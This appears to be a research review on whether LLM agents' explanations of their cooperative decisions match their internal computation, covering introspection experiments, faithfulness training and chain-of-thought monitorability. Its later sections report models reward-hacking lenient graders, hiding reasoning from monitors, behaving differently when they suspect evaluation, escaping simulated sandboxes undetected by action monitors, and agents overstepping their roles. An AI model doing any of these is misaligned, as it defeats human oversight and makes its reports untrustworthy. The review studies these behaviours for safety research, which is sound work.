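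Yan and colleagues also put ten of the behaviours they had found, including coalition building and reciprocal exchange, into the prompt of an untrained agent, and its average game score rose by 14%. Since they added all ten at once, we can't tell whether reciprocal exchange contributed. They describe causal relationships and the model's internals as largely untested.

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) read the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as it played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five kinds of scripted opponent. At each token of the model's written reasoning, they estimated which words its activations made more likely and kept the top 20. Words about exploitation appeared in these lists but not in the written reasoning in 74% of rounds, and words about punishment did so in 71%.

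This suggests that the written reasoning was incomplete, but not that the unwritten concepts affected the choice. Tirapongprasert and colleagues left testing that, by removing the concepts, to future work. Reciprocity words such as "mirror" followed much the same pattern through the reasoning against every opponent, including those that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random, so their presence doesn't show that the model was responding to what its partner had just done. The list of reciprocity words also included "tit" and "tat", which can be fragments of unrelated words.

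### Testing "because you cooperated last round"

Each of these studies covers part of what it would take to compare an explanation with the computation behind it. A full comparison has five steps:

1. Turn the stated reason into a variable that can take different values.
2. Find a trace of that variable in the activations.
3. Check that the trace is active when the model decides.
4. Remove the trace, or replace it with its value from a contrasting case.
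5. See whether the choice changes as the explanation implies.

Suppose an agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma says, "I cooperated because you cooperated last round." The variable is the partner's last move. The explanation implies that the agent would have been less likely to cooperate if the partner had defected and everything else had been the same. Researchers can test this first without looking inside the model, by running it many times with each combination of last moves. These invented figures show how often the agent then cooperates:

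| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent had cooperated** | 90% | 60% |
| **Agent had defected** | 40% | 10% |

In the invented case, the partner's cooperation raises the agent's cooperation rate by an average of 30 percentage points (from 35% to 65%), and the agent's own previous cooperation raises it by an average of 50 (from 25% to 75%). *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) calls the first effect reciprocity and the second persistence, and finds that persistence was stronger in the agents it examined. Reciprocity was positive in four models and negative in Qwen. An explanation that credits the partner's move fails if that move has no effect or the opposite effect. The explanation in the invented case passes this test, although it omits the agent's habit of repeating its previous move.

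Researchers look for a trace of the partner's last move by training a probe to detect it in the model's activations. The training histories must vary that move independently of the agent's own last move and the number of earlier cooperative rounds, or the probe might detect one of those instead. The probe should also work on histories with new wording, such as moves labelled "Circle" and "Square".

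Next, they check the probe's score just before the agent commits to an action, because a model's conclusions can change while it reasons. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' model often failed to recognise an opponent that copied its last move. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with this mistake, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier.

The choice of layer also matters. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that activations in Llama-3-8B favoured defection up to layer 23. The probability of cooperation then rose to 0.95 at layer 30 but ended at 0.39, so someone who looked only at layer 30 would have expected the model to cooperate.

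To replace the trace, let *u* be the probe's direction scaled to length 1. Researchers measure *u* · *h* in the original run, where the partner cooperated, and in a matched run where the partner defected. Calling these values *s*C and *s*D, they change the original activations to

*h*′ = *h* + (*s*D − *s*C)*u*

Along this direction, the activations now look as if the partner had defected, and in all directions at right angles to it they are unchanged. A real defection by the partner lowers the agent's rate of cooperation from 90% to about 60%. If the intervention lowers it by the same amount, the trace accounts for the whole effect of the partner's move in this situation. If the rate stays near 90%, the model either didn't use this trace or had the same information elsewhere. If it falls to 20%, the intervention has disturbed something else.

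Two controls help to rule out coincidental effects. A change of the same size in a random direction should have little effect, and so should a value copied from another run in which the partner cooperated. Conversely, copying the value from a run with a cooperating partner into a run with a defecting one should raise cooperation.

Replacing activations is more complicated when the agent writes out its reasoning. If it has already written "my partner cooperated", it can still read this in its own text after researchers change the activations at the final token. The researchers would have to change activations from the point where the agent reads the history, then let it write its reasoning again.

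The result still concerns how often the agent cooperates, while the agent's explanation is about one particular choice. A model picks each token by comparing its probabilities with a random number. If an agent answers in a single word, researchers can keep that number fixed and see whether the choice changes. If the cooperation rate fell from 90% to 60%, the choice would change in a third of the cases in which the agent had cooperated. In the other two thirds, the agent would have cooperated anyway, so the reason "because you cooperated" would not have made the difference.

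Even when the choice does change, the agent might be rewarding its partner, expecting it to cooperate again, or copying the last word in the log. Telling the agent that its partner's next move will be random removes the second possibility, and giving the two players different names for the same moves makes copying less likely. If the partner's last move still affects the choice after both changes, reciprocity becomes a much more convincing explanation.

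## Can a model report its own computation?

Replacing activations to test an agent's stated reason takes many runs and access to the model's internals. Asking the agent would take far less work, but its answer is useful only if it depends on the activations that produced the decision.

### Introspection and privileged access

In the narrow sense used here, a model introspects when an internal state causes its report of that state and the report is more accurate than one an outsider could give from the model's behaviour alone. Researchers call the second condition privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as a human example, since people know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour.

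A report can be accurate without being introspective. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it learned to say so in training.

A model can also seem to have privileged access to its computation when it is only judging its own output. In one experiment, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* explains that when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. It was apparently judging the sentence, which any reader could do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, cites a related finding that models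 predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures. Similarly, an agent that has just sent a teammate everything the teammate asked for could call itself cooperative by reading its own messages.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey put a known internal state into a model so that the model's report could be compared with it. For the concept "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. In a new prompt that didn't mention bread, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the difference to the model's activations at one layer while it read the question and answered.

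To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before writing the concept's name, and then name it correctly. The order matters because the added activations themselves make the model more likely to write "bread", and it could then infer from its own text that something was odd. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never reported one. The injections also didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so its reports weren't just a general tendency to say yes.

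In most trials the model failed to report the injected concept, sometimes even when the injection was clearly affecting its response. With "ocean" injected, one response read, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model did worse without the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. An agent is therefore unlikely to volunteer such a report during a task.

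In another experiment, Lindsey tested explanations after the fact by inserting an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as if the model had written it. In the next turn, Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added activations for that word to the text before it, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same, so the difference must have come from the earlier activations. This is evidence against Sarkar's premise that a model explaining itself has no access to the activations behind its earlier output. It also shows that such access can mislead, since the model claimed a word it hadn't chosen.

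### Detecting a change without identifying it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the planting experiment with 821 concepts in two large open-weight models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. "Apple" made up 74.8% of its wrong guesses. If the model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have resembled the injected concepts. The paper concludes that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

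The model may not have recognized much when it named the right concept, either. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped adding the activations before the model began to answer, it reported injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, especially when the injection was in a later layer. Many of the correct names had apparently come from the activations still pushing the model towards the word as it answered.

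The 53.9% probably also includes some false detections, because Qwen sometimes said yes to false claims. At one of the better settings, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so a general tendency to say yes can't explain all of the detections.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how Gemma 3 27B detects injected thoughts. They found "gate" features that make the model answer "No" by default. An injection activates many other features, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When an opening already announced an injected thought, resetting the gates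 lowered the rate at which the model named the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming seems to depend largely on other parts of the model.

Models learn in training to answer "No" by default. Before its later training, Gemma reported an injection about as often when there was none (42.3%) as when there was one. Later training removed the false alarms but also seems to have made models deny real injections. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9% by including a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, and false alarms hardly increased. An agent's statement that nothing influenced it is therefore weak evidence that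 nothing did.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which saying yes doesn't help. The model saw ten labelled words and had to give the label of the one whose activations the researchers had changed, or answer "none". Three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right word in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers also found one or two attention heads in each model that helped determine which word it chose. Redirecting these heads to another word often changed the answer to match, so the reports depended on an internal state.

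The reports also depended on the labels, which were irrelevant. In trials without a change, Llama reported one about 3% of the time when the labels were letters in alphabetical order and about 87% of the time when they were digits in random order.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that none of eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters did better than chance when asked whether their computation had been altered. The models answered benchmark questions, and Ferrara altered part of their computation in some of the runs. In the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes, probes detected them in the activations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so the activations contained information that the models' answers didn't convey. A model that researchers had trained to make this kind of report was right in all 200 test trials.

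These two studies tested models of similar size, so size can't explain why their results disagree. Their conditions differed more, since Zou and colleagues chose the layer, strength and concepts that gave each model its best results, while Ferrara tried many kinds of change during ordinary questions. This fits the conclusion in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable.

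### Reporting a preference

Planted concepts are a poor proxy for an agent's reasons for helping because they are anomalies, and an agent that helps out of reciprocity has nothing unusual to detect. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied reports about preferences that drive ordinary choices, which are closer to an agent's reasons for helping.

Researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, for example between two washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character had randomly generated weights for five attributes, such as noise and price. The training data included the choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights, then compared its answers with the weights implied by its choices.

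Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its stated weights had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had become able to describe its preferences although nobody had trained it to. It could not have guessed the answers from common sense, because the weights were random.

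To find out whether the preferences caused the reports, Atkinson and colleagues created 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's preferences, but one started from the early version and the other from the later one. The researchers estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to the model's decisions and to its reports. They then measured how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others.

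The models also differed in where they stored the preferences. In the inaccurate models, decisions relied most on layer 49 but reports relied most on layer 38. In the accurate models, both relied most on layer 38. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a preference only if training stores it in an early enough layer for later layers to put it into words. When they trained only the early layers of a smaller model that couldn't report its preferences, its reports became markedly more accurate.

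So two agents could make the same choices while only one bases its description of its preferences on the representation that drives those choices. But even for the accurate models, the similarity was 0.34, so decisions and reports overlapped only partly. The reports also describe a preference that holds across many choices, and can't explain why the model made a particular choice.

Models can describe some of their preferences without this special training. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to use its own beliefs to make choices, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The weights it said it gave to different factors correlated at 0.46 with those implied by its choices, and at 0.71 after it was trained on examples of accurate reports.

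### Training a model to describe its activations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model, using interpretability methods to supply the correct answers:

1. What does this feature respond to? The correct answers came from existing automated descriptions of the features.
2. What happens if we replace these activations? The researchers ran the target on "Paris is the capital of", inserted activations from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether and how the answer changed.
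3. What happens if we remove this hint? The researchers compared the target's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "Hint: A".

They then trained a copy of the target and a different model on the same examples. These are the shares of new cases in which each correctly predicted both whether the answer of the target, Qwen3-8B, would change and what it would be:

| Model giving the explanation | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
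|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen predicted itself better than Llama did on both tasks, but only after training. The untrained model said that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change. This underreporting resembles the omissions in the hidden-hint tests.

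On the first kind of question, Li and colleagues had models describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. A model judge gave Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features 76 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B's descriptions of them 70. However, the earlier Llama-3-8B scored 77, so a closely related model did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself.

### Does the advantage show introspection?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model can explain its own activations better than another model can because of how it is built. It already computes with activations of that kind, while the other model has to learn to interpret them. The advantage therefore doesn't require a separate process for self-inspection.

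The feature results support this. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6 on describing ordinary activations from Llama-3.1-8B, and 33.8 after Li and colleagues trained a translation between the two models' activations. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 on its own activations. In this task and the one with replaced activations, the researchers supplied the activations as an extra input, so the model wasn't reporting a state that had arisen in its own run.

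The hint task needs a different explanation, because the model received only text. It may have worked out internally what it would answer without the hint and reported the result. Singh and colleagues make this objection to experiments in which models predict their own behaviour. The same explanation would also fit a result in *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). Without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.2 predicted what it would choose in ethical dilemmas after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to those choices than its immediate answers were. An agent might similarly predict that it will cooperate without being able to say why.

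Singh and colleagues accept that a model detecting a planted concept has privileged access to its own state, since the text contains no clue that the concept is there. But they argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent its own state as a state. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and the state would cause them, but nobody would say the program was reflecting on itself.

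Singh and colleagues also tested what models detect. In some trials they injected a concept into the model's activations, as Lindsey had. In others they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in the prompt-only trials. Even when they offered "manipulation through the text" as a possible answer, neither model reliably told the two kinds of trial apart. Both models may have been reacting to anything unusual.

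Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, as long as the internal state causes the report and the report isn't a direct translation of that state into words. This part of the dispute is about what should count as introspection. A report that reliably depended on the relevant state would be useful to someone checking an agent's explanation, even if the model didn't represent that state as its own. The confusion between text and injections matters more in practice, because a model may misreport where an influence came from.

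Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, ask how difficult these reporting tasks are. They changed OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences, by four times the activations' typical size, and asked the model to identify the sentence. Early in training, a probe identified the sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of its main training, the model was right in 89.6% of trials, but in only 37.7% when the researchers made the change at a later layer.

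Even in networks with random weights, a probe could identify the sentence in up to 31.5% of trials, compared with 11.5% when nothing had changed. The network's design alone carries some information about the change forward. A model that reports the location may therefore be using an obvious trace, and its success is weak evidence that it could report the less obvious parts of a decision. But Rubin and colleagues don't rule out introspection.

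The experiments with planted concepts show that a model's internal states can cause its reports about them when the text does not reveal the concept. The critics' results cast doubt on whether this reflects a general ability to inspect computation. The evidence from trained preferences is more relevant to explanations of decisions, but it comes from narrow tasks in which the researchers instilled the preferences.

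### What could an agent report about why it helped?

None of these studies asked an agent why it had cooperated, so applying them to cooperation is an inference. Suppose an agent says, "I helped because you helped me earlier." The earlier help is in the message log, so the agent can mention it without introspection. But the log doesn't show how much that help influenced the decision.

An agent might be able to report that a teammate's earlier help influenced its decision if the feature representing that help was active when it decided and also affected what it wrote afterwards. Researchers could test this by adapting the method of Atkinson and colleagues. They would train agents to make helping decisions using randomly chosen weights for a teammate's past help, what the agent gives up by helping, and the benefit to the group, then ask the agents to state those weights. If the stated weights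 matched the decisions, the researchers could check whether the decisions and the reports relied on the same components of the model.

Researchers could also strengthen a reciprocity feature while the agent decides, then return it to normal before asking for an explanation. Otherwise the agent might mention reciprocity only because the stronger feature makes words about it more likely. If the agent helped more often and also cited reciprocity more often, its explanation would be connected in some way to the altered state. To show that the explanation was more than a guess from the agent's behaviour, researchers would have to compare it with the one another model gives after seeing the same log and decision.

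An agent will find it harder to report whether it would have helped anyway, because that question is about a run that never happened. The hint experiment suggests that training can teach a model to predict what it would have done, at least when the factor in question is a single line of text. Models also often confused text with injections, so an agent may be unable to tell whether it was inclined to help because of a teammate's persuasive message or because of a habit it brought to the task.

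A model probably can't report how training produced that habit. If training rewarded a tester for approving patches, the tester may lean strongly towards approval, and it might even report that leaning accurately. But its activations during a decision reflect the result of training and need not contain any record of the rewards that led to it. The Diplomacy agent, for example, could have kept sending duplicate messages without representing the reward that had encouraged them. If an agent says that it helps because training rewarded helpfulness, it may be right, but anyone who knows how companies train language models could make the same guess. Checking the agent's explanation would require the training records, or a comparison with a model trained without that reward.

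## Can training make explanations more faithful?

Li and colleagues trained a model to predict, when asked, whether removing a hint would change its answer. A team would benefit more from an agent that mentions such an influence in its explanation without being asked. Researchers have tried to train this behavior with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model either for naming a factor that changed its decision or for writing reasoning that its answer then follows.

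### Rewarding disclosure of a planted cause

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) turns the hidden-hint test into a training method. One example asks why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Suppose the model answers "to be helpful". The researchers then add one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and the model answers "to take credit". Nothing else changed, so a faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly". If adding the word hadn't changed the answer, the explanation should leave it out.

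The training has five steps:

1. Record the model's answers to a question with and without an insertion, using a setting that removes chance from its choice of words. The insertion is either a single word that fits the sentence or a biased hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".
2. Label the insertion influential if the two answers differ.
3. In a new conversation, show the model the question with the insertion and the answer it gave, and have it write 16 explanations.
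4. Give an explanation 1 point if it mentions an influential insertion or omits one without influence, and 0 points otherwise.
5. Adjust the model so that explanations with above-average scores become more likely.

Half of the insertions in the data were influential, so a model that always or never mentions them gets only half the points. The final score is the correlation between influence and mention across a whole dataset, which is 0 for either of these models and 1 for a perfect match. If both kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.5 means that the explanation correctly mentions or omits the insertion in 75% of cases.

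For comparison, Cheah and colleagues also trained models on correct answers to a yes-or-no question: did this insertion change your decision? The table gives the correlations for both kinds of training:

| Insertion | Model | Answering yes or no, untrained | Answering yes or no, trained | Explaining, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.013 | 0.537 | 0.536 |
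| Single word | Qwen3-8B | 0.110 | 0.552 | 0.404 |
| Biased hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.036 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Biased hint | Qwen3-8B | 0.032 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

The models that had learned to answer yes or no still didn't mention the insertions when they explained their decisions. They often gave generic explanations, such as saying that the word had no effect. A model can therefore learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it, and disclosure seems to have come from reinforcement learning.

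The figures for biased hints may be unreliable, though, because two different tasks have the same results to three decimal places and the same best score on unfamiliar datasets, 0.691. One set may be a copying error, so the single-word results are safer evidence. They correspond to being right in about 77% of cases for Llama and 70% for Qwen.

The models applied what they had learned to new datasets much better than to new kinds of influence. Llama, trained only on single words, showed some transfer to biased hints, scoring 0.178. Qwen showed none, and neither model transferred the skill from hints to single words. Cheah and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. Because transfer is limited, a tester agent that has learned to disclose a teacher's opinion may still not disclose a bonus.

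The labels may also be out of date, because the researchers computed them once, from the original model, before training changed it. If a word that used to reverse the model's answer no longer does, the reward favours a statement that was true of the original model but is false of the trained one. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the model's decisions moving closer to the old labels. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final test compares the explanations with the trained model's decisions or the original model's.

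Training also made the explanations shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. The models didn't simply copy more of the question to be sure of including the right word. But the software detected mentions by searching for forms of that word, so an explanation saying "secretly made no difference" would count as disclosing the insertion's influence.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

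Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start from the needs of a monitor, a model that reads another model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The monitor can learn nothing from that reasoning unless it carries some information about what the model will do. They measure this with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt *X*, written reasoning *Z* and output *O*, it is

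*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = average of log₂ [ *p*(*O* | *Z*, *X*) ÷ *p*(*O* | *X*) ]

The fraction compares the probability of the output once the reasoning is known with its probability from the prompt alone. The logarithm gives the result in bits.

Suppose a tester receives the same patch many times. In half of the runs it writes reasoning in favour of the patch and then approves it 90% of the time. In the other half it writes reasoning against the patch and approves it 10% of the time. Someone who sees only the prompt would put the chance of approval at 50%. A run where the decision follows the reasoning contributes log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or 0.85 bits. A run where the decision goes against the reasoning contributes log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or −2.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits. The average would be 1 bit if the decision always followed the reasoning, and 0 if the two were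 unrelated.

To use this as a reward, Anwar and colleagues have the model write 16 pieces of reasoning for each prompt, each followed by an output. The software calculates each output's probability after its own reasoning and its average probability after all 16 pieces. It then adds the logarithm of the ratio, adjusted for output length and capped, to the ordinary task reward. The method requires no labelling. Like the prediction test, it measures how much a text helps to predict a decision, but here the model itself makes the prediction, and the decision is the one that the text led up to.

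The tasks all left room for cheating. In one, a program earned full reward by passing two visible tests, even if it only contained the expected answers to those two. A hidden third test showed whether the program worked. In another, the software that marked maths problems accepted any negative number as correct. An earlier version of the paper, from June 2026, describes a third task, in which the model translated theorems into the formal language Lean and earned reward for any statement that compiled, including empty ones.

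The main comparison was with training that lacked the mutual-information reward. A more demanding benchmark rewarded the model whenever a monitor reading only its reasoning judged the output correctly, but that method needs correct labels, which developers usually don't have. The mutual-information reward kept reasoning about as easy to monitor as the benchmark did, and it reduced cheating. Without it, reasoning sometimes became misleading even when training put no pressure on what the model wrote. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to omit its intent, but the reward also worked under that kind of pressure. The June version adds that the reward can restore informative reasoning in a separate stage after other training.

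One of the maths problems asks how much of the smaller of two melting snowballs is left when the larger has lost half its volume. Without the extra reward, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached one half in its reasoning but answered −50, which the software accepted. A monitor that read the reasoning judged the answer genuine. With the extra reward, the model reached one half in its reasoning and gave that as its answer. The correct answer is one fifth, so the reasoning was still wrong, but a reader could now tell from it what the model would answer.

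### When text and decision agree but the cause is missing

The snowball reward paid for agreement between text and output. Agreement is different from naming the cause, as two invented testers show:

| | Tester A | Tester B |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour** | Approves every patch that passes its tests | Approves 80% of patches from senior coders and 20% from junior ones, whatever the tests show |
| **Reasoning** | "The tests passed" before every approval | "This looks sound" before every approval, "This needs work" before every rejection |
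| **Names the cause** | Yes | No |
| **Mutual information** | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |

Tester A gives its real reason but scores zero. Its approval is already certain once the prompt shows that the tests passed, so its reasoning can't make the decision easier to predict. Tester B never mentions seniority, yet it gets the highest score possible at its rates of approval because its reasoning always matches its decision. Mentioning seniority wouldn't raise its score. The coder's rank is part of the prompt and is the same in all 16 runs, so a sentence about it doesn't help predict which runs end in approval.

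Anwar and colleagues are clear that mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, and that an after-the-fact justification or a text that repeats the output can also supply it. They split the total in two, where *Y* is the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*)

Only the first term on the right helps the monitor. Reasoning that reveals how a program will be laid out, but not whether it cheats, adds only to the second. In their experiments, the monitor's accuracy generally rose with the total, so this was less of a problem than it could have been. They also never saw reasoning turn into a copy of the output. A more basic limit for explanations of cooperation is that *Y* has to be a property of the output and perhaps the prompt. *Y* can therefore be whether a tester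 approved an untested patch, but not whether it did so to please the coder.

Cheah and colleagues' reward works better for Tester B. If changing "junior" to "senior" turns a rejection into an approval, the change shows that seniority affected the decision, and the explanation has to mention it to earn the point. Like the hidden-hint test, however, the reward covers only planted factors, and only those strong enough to reverse the decision. If Tester B was already going to approve a patch and the coder's rank only made it more certain, it would lose the point for mentioning the rank.

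The reward also doesn't show how a model knows what influenced it. The model could learn from many examples that words like "secretly" tend to change answers, and an outsider could learn that too. One check is to train a different model on the same labels and compare how well the two predict the first model's behavior. Li and colleagues made that comparison for removed hints, and the model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did.

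### Models that need to write less

Other developments are making written reasoning less informative. OpenAI found in November 2026 that models which predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers train models to predict text, so lower perplexity is close to what they are aiming for.

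draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with more unwritten reasoning, and argues that every leading company should publish how the two are related in its own models. The post also cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes text through the same layers several times before producing a token. That would give a model more room to reason without writing.

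In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what their written reasoning contained, even when told that someone was monitoring it. Larger models had more control, but control declined with longer reasoning and with further training after the initial stage. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. Both results can be right if the effect depends on the kind of later training, but developers can no longer assume that more of it will keep reasoning candid.

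AISI has seen a similar decline in its own tests of models before release. In its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

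Both times are estimates, and maths problems differ from team decisions. But a person often takes less than 40 minutes to decide whether to approve a patch or answer a teammate's request, so a model with this ability might make such a decision without relying on anything it writes.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they leave things out unprompted. They may also write differently when they suspect a test. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

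A record of actions doesn't fully make up for the loss. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the least protected of its simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what an agent can do), a monitor checked only the agent's actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that 45% of the model's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour needs long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

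### From quiz questions to teammates

Neither group of researchers tested its training method on decisions agents make when they interact. Cheah and colleagues used questions about everyday situations, common sense and whether one sentence follows from another. In Anwar and colleagues' main experiments, a single model wrote code, solved maths problems or translated theorems. AISI's figures also describe individual models.

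The first method could be adapted to the information-sharing game that Yadav and colleagues designed. Researchers would add a line to an agent's prompt, for example that a teammate had sent it something in the last round, and reward the agent for mentioning this only if it changed whether the agent shared. But agents vary from run to run, and the line may change the decision in only some runs, so a reward based on one answer with the line and one without would often misjudge whether the line mattered. Researchers would have to run each case many times and decide how large an effect must be before an explanation has to mention it.

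The mutual-information reward would be easier to apply, since it needs no labels. It might make agents more dependable partners, because their reasoning would better predict what they do next. But an agent that says it will withhold information and then does so would get as much reward as one that says it will share information and then shares it.

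## How can an explanation be tied to an agent's role and output?

Training can change what agents write about their decisions. A team can also keep records that let it rely less on what the agents write. Suppose the tester reports, "I approved the patch because I am the tester, and my approval got the fix released." Its teammates can use those records to check part of this without trusting the tester.

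### What the log can confirm

As with the tester's earlier note, the log and the assignment can confirm the approval and the role, but not that the role was the reason for the approval. The new claim is that the approval got the fix released. The log might show a release two minutes after the approval, but if the coordinator releases every patch at six o'clock, approved or not, the approval made no difference. If the release software blocks any patch without an approval, its rules show that the release depended on the approval. Otherwise, someone has to rerun the case without the approval.

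Even the parts of an explanation that a log can confirm depend on what the team records. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. For each step, they recorded which agent acted, everything it received and produced, and its exchanges with tools. They also kept the agents' prompts, which set out their duties. An AI agent that searched these records for the step that caused the failure found it in 30% of runs, but in only 19% when the researchers hid what the agents had received. A record of only the tester's messages would have a similar gap, since it wouldn't show which test report the tester had received.

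Software can do some of the checking when one agent hands work to another. *Maat* (2026) describes fixed rules that check for missing fields, details that change from one handoff to the next, and actions outside an agent's declared role. It reports that public evidence for the role check is still limited. A fixed rule can easily enforce "testers may not edit code", but enforcing "block risky patches" requires judgement.

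### How often agents break their role

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. Across 1,642 runs, 1.5% of the labelled failures were agents disobeying their role, and 13.2% were agents acting against their own reasoning. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how likely an agent is to break its role in any one run. The models were from GPT-4o's generation.

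The figure for roles is low partly because the taxonomy has separate types for missing and incorrect verification. A tester that approves a patch without running the tests would probably fall under one of those, even though it has failed at its job. In the taxonomy, disobeying a role is closer to doing another agent's job. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, the agent playing chief product officer sometimes made decisions that belonged to the chief executive. A change to ChatDev's roles raised its success rate by 9.4%.

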